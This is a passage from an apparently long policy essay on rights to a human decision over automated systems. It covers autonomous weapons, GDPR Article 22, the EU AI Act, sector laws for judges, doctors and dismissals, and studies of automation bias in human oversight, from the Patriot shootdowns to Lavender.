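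Someone also has to find out what the public conscience dictates, for example from surveys or governments' statements. In August 2024 the Holy See welcomed a Vienna conference on autonomous weapons as a sign of a growing "conscience publique". But people who attend such a conference are usually worried already, so their concern is weak evidence of what everyone else thinks.

The legal argument also makes the moral one less secure. Heyns thought that if machine killing was inherently wrong, it would stay wrong however well machines performed. But if people saw autonomous weapons kill far fewer civilians than soldiers do, many might stop objecting, and the clause, which depends on public conscience, would then no longer protect victims from being killed by a machine.

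The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems & the dictates of public conscience* (2017) avoids some of this difficulty. It asks states to agree on limits both to ensure compliance with the law of war and to satisfy ethical concerns. States can then adopt a limit for ethical reasons without proving that the law already requires it.

### The Holy See

The Holy See, a party to the CCW, has defended the in-principle claim longer and more consistently than most governments. In May 2014 Archbishop Silvano Tomasi told the convention's first expert meeting on the subject that autonomous weapons have a deficit that obeying the law of war cannot correct by itself. In the same speech, carried in Vatican Radio's *Archb. Tomasi* (2014), he also warned of the "dehumanization of warfare". In 2024 the Holy See said that such weapons "can never be morally responsible subjects" and urged states not to develop them.

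Pope Leo XIV repeated the position in his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, published on 25 May 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) quotes the encyclical's demand that the decision to use lethal force remain under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". At the end of October the Pope said that artificial intelligence must be "disarmed".

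In *The machines must not choose who dies*, Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit and humanitarian worker, adds the fairness argument that automated force will fall hardest on people who can neither build such weapons nor resist them. More accurate weapons would reduce the harm to those people but leave them just as unable to respond to it.

In November the Holy See submitted a working paper to the CCW's review conference. The journalist Daniel Payne reports in *Vatican To UN Weapons Conference* that the Holy See argued that machines can only calculate, whereas moral judgement involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising others as people. It also said that artificial intelligence had made war more impersonal by "reducing victims to data".

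RIIAL, a Latin American church network, published a fuller account, *Santa Sede*. The paper treats obeying the law of war as necessary but insufficient, because doing so leaves open whether an army may delegate lethal force at all. It cites the Martens clause for the idea that conduct can offend public conscience even if no rule expressly forbids it. It also says proportionality requires good faith and prudence, which it considers irreplaceable human virtues.

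The Holy See also warns about performance problems, including biased data, programming errors, cyberattacks and opposing algorithms that set off an escalation nobody intended. Engineers could in principle reduce all of these. The paper is also unusually practical about supervision. The Holy See says software should give officers a real opportunity to question a recommendation and refuse to use force, and that a nominal supervisor does not provide real control if operations move too fast for that.

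The Holy See asks for a moratorium on developing and using lethal autonomous weapons. It also wants states to expressly ban any that "target human beings" or can be expected to cause "accidental human casualties", as quoted in Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

That wording does not quite match the argument from dignity. A weapon that sinks a warship may kill 200 sailors. Their deaths would not be accidental, but a state could claim that the prohibition does not apply because the weapon's target profile describes a ship. The same state could not use a weapon against an empty radar truck if it expected the blast to kill a farmer nearby. The farmer's death would be worse under the law of war, because he is a civilian. But under the dignity argument, the sailors have the same complaint as an infantryman whom a machine selects by his shape,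 because nobody decided on that attack or could have spared them. The ICRC recognised this problem in its 2018 paper, which said that ethical concerns might also limit weapons aimed at objects, depending on the danger to people in or near them.

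## Rights to a human decision in civilian law, 2016 to 2026

In some parts of civilian life, people already have a right to a human decision that they can enforce in court. The best-known example is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 and continues the approach of the 1995 directive and the French law of 1978. Lawmakers and judges have since made narrower rules for courts, medicine and employment. Most of these rules don't make clear whether a person must decide because software makes too many mistakes, or for a reason that would remain even if the software improved.

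### How Article 22 works

The GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Stopping someone's pension has legal effects. Refusing someone a car loan does not change their legal rights, but it is significant enough to count. The preamble's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment that involves no human.

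In guidelines of 2017, Europe's data protection authorities required human review by someone with the authority and competence to change the result. A bank therefore cannot avoid the rule by having a clerk click "refuse" on files he never opens. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed on suspicion of fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases, but the judges were not convinced that the review was much more than symbolic.

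Software may still make a significant decision alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Stricter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. If the bank relies on a contract or on consent, the nurse can demand that a person intervene, explain her view and contest the refusal. PANELFIT's *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller*, guidance from an EU-funded project, adds that the reviewer should assess all relevant data, including anything new she provides.

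In these cases, Article 22 lets a machine make the first decision and gives people the right to have a human review it. A bank could automatically refuse ten thousand applicants and have its staff reconsider only the two hundred who complain.

Lawyers disagree about the purpose of the rule. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, makes an in-principle claim by connecting the rule with human dignity and saying it protects a person from becoming the "mere object of a machine decision". But under the preamble, companies should also use sound statistics, reduce errors and prevent discrimination, which are concerns about performance. The exceptions fit neither view perfectly. If the right protects a person's dignity, she can reasonably waive it by consenting, but it is harder to see why a national parliament should be able to waive it for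 her.

### When a score counts as the decision

Many lenders buy their scores from a credit agency. The agency can then say it decided nothing, while the lender can say its staff made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The case was the court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

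A lender had refused a loan to a woman the court called OQ after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but cited trade secrecy in refusing to say which factors it used and how it weighted them. It also said its customers made the actual decisions.

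The CJEU applied the three conditions of Article 22 to the score itself.

1. There must be a decision. The court read this word broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay a loan.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software produced the probability by profiling, and nobody disputed this.
3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The German court had found that a bank drew "strongly" on the score and that a low one led to refusal in almost all cases.

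The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would have no duty under the GDPR to explain the logic behind it, and the bank could not explain it because it generally did not have the information. The court therefore held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision, which is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties now fall on the credit agency as well as the lender.

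This approach depends on how much the machine's output influenced the result, regardless of who formally made the decision. The court did not say how much influence is too much. A bank that follows the score in almost every case is covered, but one that departs from it in three cases out of ten may not be. Frequent agreement doesn't prove influence, because a careful analyst who reads every file will also nearly always agree with a score that is nearly always right. As scores improve, it becomes harder to distinguish her from a clerk who follows the score without reading the files.

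In February 2025 the same court strengthened the right to an explanation. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to the data. Such an explanation helps people contest a decision, whether a person or a machine made it.

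### Attempts to loosen the rule

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU law. The new text would have listed the cases in which fully automated decisions are allowed. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from a general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, made a similar complaint.

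The change of form mattered less than the critics suggested, because "forbidden except in these cases" and "allowed only in these cases" cover the same decisions. The change to the contract exception mattered more. A bank that has loan officers cannot easily claim that it was *necessary* for a program to decide alone, but the Commission's text would have allowed automation under this exception even if a person could have made the decision.

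The member states' governments appear to have rejected the proposed changes to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported in March that the first compromise text in the Council, where the governments negotiate, had dropped them. The Council agreed its position on 21 October, and a summary in Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) lists changes to several parts of the GDPR but none to Article 22. The law isn't final, because talks with the European Parliament begin only once it has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

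Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they tell people about them, let people respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. A stricter rule remains for sensitive data. The new text counts a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", so British courts will have to interpret "meaningful", a word that negotiators on autonomous weapons in Geneva have also struggled with.

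### What the AI Act requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 approaches the problem through the design of the software. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many that assess creditworthiness, select job applicants or help judges apply the law. The companies that develop them must make it possible for the people who oversee them to do the following:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
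- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system safely.

A separate article requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These rules do not require a person to approve each decision. A bank could let a program refuse loans while a trained supervisor "on the loop" watches for problems. The nurse whose loan the program refused would still have to rely on the GDPR for a human review.

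Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of suspects. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20 per cent of false matches. One reviewer would let through 200 of every 1,000 false matches, while two who make their mistakes independently would let through 40. If the second reviewer always agrees with the first, the number is still 200, so it is essential that they verify matches separately. EU or national law can waive the two-person check for police, border, migration and asylum authorities if it would be disproportionate. These authorities can arrest or deport people, so false matches may do the most harm in the cases where the check can be waived.

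The duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. Most were due to begin in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late. According to Digital Policy Alert, negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed on 7 May 2026 to set new dates, and the Parliament voted on 16 June. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that the amending law was adopted on 29 June. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit, employment and courts, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

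The delay gives regulators time to consider whether this kind of oversight works. Based on a study of such policies, the legal scholar Ben Green has argued that people often cannot do what the rules expect of them.

### Three fields compared

Rules for particular professions usually specify both what must be decided and who must decide it. This table lists the grounds that best fit each text and the debate around it.

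| Rule | What it reserves | For whom | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, recital 61 (2024) | The final decision in a court case | Judges | Judicial authority |
| China's Supreme People's Court, opinion (2022) | Court rulings | Judges | Authority and answerability |
| Colombia's Constitutional Court, T-323 (2024) | Assessing facts, reasoning and deciding | Judges | Due process |
| California, SB 1120 (2024) | Refusing, delaying or reducing care on grounds of medical necessity | Doctors and other qualified licensed professionals | The patient's individual circumstances |
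| Illinois, HB 1806 (2025) | Therapeutic conversation and decisions | Licensed therapists | Safety and professional competence |
| California, SB 947 (2026) | Confirming a dismissal or punishment that relies mainly on software | Anyone the employer directs to do it | Error and bias |

### Judges

Recital 61 of the AI Act allows tools that support judges but adds that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not create a duty by itself. The binding articles treat many judicial tools as high-risk without banning them.

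In a December 2022 opinion, China's Supreme People's Court stated that AI may not replace judges in deciding cases, however advanced the technology becomes. AI results may serve only as a reference, judges bear the final responsibility, and users may stop using the tools at any time. But the court also endorsed software that warns court managers when a ruling departs from those in similar cases. Judges who expect to have to explain every departure may start to follow the software, even though the decision is formally theirs.

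In January 2023 a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, included answers from ChatGPT in a judgment. He ruled for the family of an autistic boy, which wanted the boy's health insurer to waive certain fees. Colombia's Constitutional Court found that the judge had not violated due process, because he had used the program only after reaching and justifying his decision. It held that AI may not replace a judge in assessing the facts, reasoning about the case or deciding it. It also required transparency about the use of AI, and told the body that administers the courts to issue guidelines.

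The court's distinction between deciding and drafting is reasonable, but it is hard to check whether a judge reached a decision before consulting a chatbot. A judge who consults one and then agrees with it can honestly believe that he would have reached the same result alone. Disclosure at least lets the losing party examine the program's output. The distinction also concerns lawyers. One of the California laws signed on 30 September 2026 prohibits them from "fully handing over core legal work" such as drafting briefs to AI, according to Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers*.

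### Doctors and therapists

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use software in deciding whether treatment is medically necessary. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the relevant field, may make that decision, after considering the patient's history and circumstances. The software may not refuse, delay or reduce care on grounds of medical necessity.

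The law restricts the use of software only for refusals, so an insurer can let a program approve a hip replacement. This distinction makes sense if the concern is error, because a wrong refusal can leave the patient in pain, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money. It would be odd if the concern were dignity, because every patient would then be owed a human decision.

A doctor can sign a decision without having thought about the patient. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the criticism. SB 1120 requires the reviewer to hold a licence and to consider the patient's history. The second requirement matters more, but a regulator needs records of the review to enforce it.

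Illinois went further in August 2025 with HB 1806, which lets therapists use AI for administrative work and, with limits, to prepare treatment plans that they then review and approve. Therapists may not let AI conduct therapeutic conversations with clients, make therapeutic decisions or detect clients' emotions. Companies may not offer AI therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials are exempt.

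The Illinois law is close to what Weizenbaum wanted, but legislators defended it mainly as protection against unqualified providers. McCarthy would have asked for a trial, and researchers have now run some. A Dartmouth team led by Michael Heinz reported in 2025 that adults who used a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks had larger reductions in symptoms of depression and anxiety than people on a waiting list. The trial had 210 participants, and staff monitored the conversations for safety. It did not compare the chatbot with a human therapist. If later trials found that the chatbot was more effective than a therapist, the Illinois law would still forbid its use as a therapist on its own. The legislature would then have to decide whether its concern had been competence or something else.

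California's AB 1979, a broader rule for medicine passed in 2026, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*.

### Dismissal in California

California's SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision. If that person cannot corroborate it, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employee must receive a written notice and can ask for a description of the data about her that the system used.

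The legislature's reasons mostly concerned performance. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) describes systems that learn from biased data and reach conclusions nobody can explain. In one example, cameras in delivery vans penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, and some drivers lost bonuses. In another, a journalist got consistently high scores from a hiring program while reading it an irrelevant Wikipedia entry in German. Supporters also cited a ResumeBuilder survey in which 60 per cent of managers used AI for important decisions about workers, and a fifth of those managers let it decide without human input. The survey is weak evidence of how common the practice is, because it comes from a company that sells help with job applications.

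Union leaders also gave a reason that better software would not address. "Bosses should have souls," said Lorena Gonzalez, the president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, in support of an earlier bill (BenefitsPRO, 2025). But the federation also sponsored SB 947, which lets a union waive the protections in a collective agreement if the agreement protects workers from algorithmic management in some other way. The law therefore lets workers trade the human check for other safeguards.

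Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the earlier bill in October 2025 because he thought its notice requirements were unfocused and its restrictions too broad. That bill would have covered hiring, promotion and most other employment decisions, for independent contractors as well as employees, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The 2026 law covers only discipline and dismissal, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR can also protect job applicants rejected by a program before they have met anyone.

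Lawmakers also weakened the human review. The June 2026 draft required the reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation", but the final text lets the reviewer corroborate the decision with the same data that the system used. Suppose a van's camera records that a driver braked hard six times in a week, and the system recommends dismissing him. A reviewer who checks only the log will find six instances of hard braking, while one who watches the video may see that a car swerved in front of him each time. The law permits either method, although a court might find that checking only the log does not corroborate the decision.

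National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* expects litigation over the word "primarily", which the statute does not define. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system in a disciplinary decision, the burden of proof shifts to the employer, which must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. The civil penalty is only 500 dollars per violation, but courts can also award damages.

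Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that SB 947 would discourage the development of tools that could reduce bias in decisions about workers. The objection is serious because human managers can be prejudiced too, and the bill does not require anyone to corroborate a dismissal that a manager decided on without software.

### Huq and the right to a good machine decision

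In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq considers four arguments for rights like Article 22 and concludes that none justifies a general right to a human decision. The arguments are that people are more accurate across the population, that the affected person has an interest in taking part and receiving reasons, that machine decisions are not individual or reasoned enough, and that machine decisions harm third parties or society. Huq argues that machines should not be used for tasks for which prediction is technically unsuitable, but that for other tasks people would usually be better protected by a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

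A score is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so about 20 per cent of applicants given a 20 per cent risk of default should default. Huq uses the term more broadly, to cover due process, privacy and discrimination too. A practical advantage of his proposal is that an auditor can run a program on thousands of files, change one fact in each and see whether the result changes, which is impossible with a loan officer.

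A calibrated score can still be seriously unfair. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from each of two towns. Its score sorts them into a group with a 60 per cent risk, which the bank refuses, and a group with a 10 per cent risk, which the bank accepts. The score is exactly calibrated in both towns.

| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would default | 50 | 20 |
| Refused (60% risk) | 80 | 20 |
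| Refused who would have repaid | 32 of 50 | 8 of 80 |
| Share of reliable applicants refused | 64% | 10% |

A reliable applicant in Town A is more than six times as likely to be refused as one in Town B. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved in 2016 that this kind of conflict is general. If two groups have different default rates and the predictions are imperfect, no scoring method can meet all three of these conditions: the scores are calibrated in both groups, reliable applicants have the same average score in both groups, and defaulters have the same average score in both groups.

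Someone therefore has to choose which kind of fairness matters more, and this looks like a case of setting priorities among values, which Moor reserved for people. But it does not show that a person must decide each application. A loan officer who estimated the risks just as well would face the same conflict, probably without noticing it. The example supports having people choose the standard publicly, which Huq could accept.

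### Binns on individual justice

In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), the computer scientist Reuben Binns defends human judgement as serving individual justice, the idea that each case should be assessed on its own merits and not by generalising from other cases. Statistical models generalise by design. SCHUFA's scoring, as the CJEU described it, rests on the assumption that people who share certain characteristics will behave alike. Adding more characteristics makes the groups smaller, but the applicant's score is still based on what other people did.

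Suppose the nurse missed three payments because she was caring for her dying father, and has since returned to full-time work. If the model has no field for these circumstances, it treats her like anyone else who missed three payments. A loan officer can recognise that the reason matters even if he has never seen such a case. Binns accepts that this discretion can conflict with other aims, including consistency. For example, the officer may believe the nurse but doubt a cleaner who tells him the same story.

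But people also generalise. The officer believes the nurse partly because, in his experience, nurses with steady jobs repay their loans. Binns must therefore hold that a person can go beyond generalisation by noticing a reason that no rule anticipated. When he wrote, this clearly distinguished people from most scoring software. A lender can now use a language model to read the nurse's letter, identify her father's illness as a possible excuse and request proof. If individual justice means only that the decision responds to unusual facts, his argument has become a performance claim, which researchers could test by giving people and models the same letters. It remains an in-principle claim if individual justice means that someone must take responsibility for treating her as an exception.

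### Volokh's test for a machine judge

Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, argues in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) that we should be willing to accept a program as a judge if its written opinions are at least as persuasive as the average judge's. To test this, he proposes a contest between the program and, say, ten average human performers, evaluated by experts who don't know which work is whose. In his view, it doesn't matter whether the program really understands the law or feels compassion, just as a patient with an accurate diagnosis need not care how the doctor's mind works.

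This contradicts Weizenbaum's claim that a right answer can rest on an unacceptable basis. Volokh has a good reply, which is that a judge's private motives are hidden too, and the legal system already relies on published reasons that others can criticise. But a persuasive opinion can still be wrong. A program that writes well might invent a convincing argument for either side, and evaluators who read only the opinion could miss a fact it left out. A fair test would have to give evaluators the whole case file and include weak cases for which no honest opinion should be persuasive.

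Evaluators would also have to agree on what good judging is. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed, a simulated war crimes appeal from an earlier experiment with American federal judges. They varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether precedent favoured him. The judges had responded to sympathy and hardly at all to precedent, while GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of whether the defendant was sympathetic. People who think judges should apply the law as it stands would prefer GPT-4o's decisions, those who value mercy would prefer the judges' decisions, and a larger experiment would not settle their disagreement.

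Passing Volokh's test would not give a program a judge's authority, but a legislature could grant that authority by changing the law, perhaps first for small claims in which both sides consent and either can appeal to a person. Anyone who had objected only that programs lack legal authority would then have to argue that the power to punish people or take their property should never belong to something that cannot be held legally accountable.

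## How well people supervise machine decisions

Many rules that put a person in or on the loop assume that she will notice when the machine is wrong. In 2003, American air defence crews missed such errors and killed two British airmen and an American pilot.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar detects objects and its software classifies them. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Brookings' *Understanding the Errors Introduced by Military AI Applications* quotes the manufacturer, Raytheon, as promising "man-in-the-loop (human) override", but the term for a person who can only override the system is "on the loop".

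John Hawley, a US Army psychologist, worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years. Hawley (2017) recounts in *Patriot Wars* that engineers took the logic of the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly and mistakes are easier to make. The army's first guidance therefore told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which left too little time for a person to handle each step. Hawley urged caution in 1992, without success.

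On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and shot it down. FlightGlobal reports that the battery was in "autonomous mode", which here means it was working alone because it lacked its communications equipment. The crew had much less information to compare than the officers in the nuclear false alarms of 1979 and 1980, who could check one set of sensors against another.

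Commanders then tried to add a human check by leaving the system in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that they could not fire until someone made them ready. In early April, radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries below him were in automatic mode. Once the launchers were ready, the first available one fired and destroyed a US Navy F-18, although nobody had decided to fire.

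The British inquiry attributed the loss of the Tornado to several causes. A minister's statement in Hansard (2004) lists the failure of the equipment that should have identified the aircraft as friendly, and overly broad criteria for classifying something as an anti-radiation missile. FlightGlobal adds the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training. After the F-18 incident, an American army board recommended a reprimand for the officer at headquarters because it thought he had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considered this hindsight, since both crews had done what the army trained them to do.

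Major General Michael Vane, who was responsible for air defence, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He also complained of "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*. Hawley thought the army itself had trusted the system naively and had not prepared its crews to supervise it. The army had trained people mainly to fight with a machine's help, which is a different job from watching the machine fight.

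### What experiments have measured

Automation bias can lead a person to fail to act because the machine gave no warning, or to follow the machine when it is wrong. Most experiments on military decisions measure the second kind of error.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's, practised five times, and then judged ten pictures. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each, and part of the aircraft was hidden. After most answers, an adviser gave an opinion and the participant could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had finished testing, and whether the advice was right.

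Participants switched 23 per cent of the time. When the adviser was an AI, people with the least background in AI switched an estimated 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their knowledge.

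A high rate of switching does not necessarily mean a high rate of error, because a person who switches to the right answer has used the adviser well. The figure of 16 per cent is also uncertain, because it is an estimate for only the 25 participants who got full marks on the two quiz questions about AI.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, came closer to measuring error. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The last three rows of the table cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

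| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Average practice score | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated rate when the AI was wrong, adjusted for other differences | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The adjusted rates are about twice the raw ones, apparently because the raw rates count every easier round with AI advice, while the adjusted rates count only the easier rounds in which that advice was wrong. On either measure, the cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public. They also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had finished its testing as when it had not, while the public switched about equally often in both cases.

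Military training may explain this, but Kahn and colleagues do not claim to have proved it. The public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. They scored little better than guessing in the practice round, so they had good reason to take advice on telling the aircraft apart. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, which makes it less likely, though still possible, that those differences explain it. The cadets finished the survey in only about 12 minutes, so the study could not test General Vane's problem of staying alert all day.

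Kahn and colleagues treat the last row as evidence of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. The row probably overstates the problem because, judging by the number of rounds, it seems to include participants who were right from the start and had no reason to switch. But aversion can kill people. By their account, the *Vincennes*'s combat system had correctly identified the Iranian airliner in 1988, and the crew rejected what it showed.

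Doctors also follow bad advice. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues reported a randomised trial in 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those given correct advice scored about 85 per cent, and those given advice with planted errors in three of the cases scored about 73 per cent. The trial was small, but it suggests that a course on AI is not enough to stop doctors from following bad advice.

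Relying on a machine may also weaken the skill a supervisor needs. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, doctors found growths in about 28 per cent of patients before the change and about 22 per cent afterwards. The 2025 study was observational, so something else may account for part of the fall.

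### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and 7 called for "meaningful" human input. He found little evidence that people can provide the oversight that any of these policies depend on.

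People both accept machines' mistakes and wrongly override their decisions. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override scores that favor releasing a defendant before trial, and tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same score. Explanations of a program's output can make people trust the output more even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it, which is a problem for Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires overseers to stay aware of the bias. Green mentions one encouraging case, in which staff at a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania overrode many of their program's errors.

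A competent reviewer can make results worse. For example, she might catch half of a program's errors but wrongly reject 2 per cent of its correct results. The table gives the outcome for 1,000 decisions.

| | Program wrong 10% of the time | Program wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without review | 100 | 10 |
| Errors she misses | 50 | 5 |
| Correct results she rejects | 18 | 20 |
| Errors after review | 68 | 25 |

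The same reviewer removes about a third of the first program's errors but more than doubles the second's. She may also become less careful as a program improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

The table gives all errors equal weight, which would be a mistake in war. If the 1,000 decisions were strikes, the second program's reviewer would spare five people whom the army had no right to attack but also let 20 lawful targets go. Many commanders should accept that exchange, though a hospital might not accept a reviewer who withheld 20 correct diagnoses to prevent five false ones.

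Green also argues that human oversight makes bad software look safe and shifts the blame to junior staff. Detroit police arrested a man because of a plainly false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the software was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The army board in the F-18 case similarly concentrated on the officer who was the last person able to stop the missile, although others had chosen the mode and designed the training.

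Courts can fall into the same habit. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a program's estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending when sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useless if it is never allowed to change a sentence, but if it does change sentences, it raises the concern the court said it had settled.

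He would make government agencies earn permission to use an algorithm in important decisions:

1. The agency justifies using the algorithm at all. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police, however accurate they became.
2. If people are to supervise it, the agency tests whether they can, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the officials who will do the work.
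3. The agency publishes the evidence, and the public or an elected body approves or rejects the plan.
4. After adoption, the agency keeps checking how officials use the algorithm, including whom their overrides help and harm.

This rule is much better than simply requiring human involvement, but it favours the existing system because nobody has to prove that officials decide well without software. A fair trial would compare people alone, the program alone and the two together, over a period long enough for reviewers to become bored.

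### Lavender and the arithmetic of review

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its partner Local Call, citing six intelligence officers, reported that Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, often only to confirm that the target was male, and knew that the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) repeats most of this account and describes the officers' approval as often "little more than a rubber stamp".

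The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, also think the claim that checks lasted seconds was probably wrong. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had accepted.

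If the original figures are right, checking all 37,000 people took about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days for one officer. An error rate of 10 per cent implies about 3,700 people wrongly marked. The military did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not a count of wrongful deaths. Confirming that a target was male would have caught almost none of these errors, because the difficult question was whether he was a militant.

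Spending an hour on each person would have taken 37,000 hours, or a little over nine weeks for a hundred analysts working 40 hours a week. This would have slowed the campaign and some intelligence would have gone stale, but a large army could have done it. If the army did check each person for only 20 seconds, it did so because it chose to attack faster.

Who was at fault depends on what happened, which is disputed. If officers approved names without thinking, the problem was automation bias, and better training or more time might have helped. If commanders knowingly accepted one wrong name in ten, the officers may have done exactly what the commanders asked, and more careful review could not have corrected a policy of accepting that risk.

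### AI-assisted targeting in Iran

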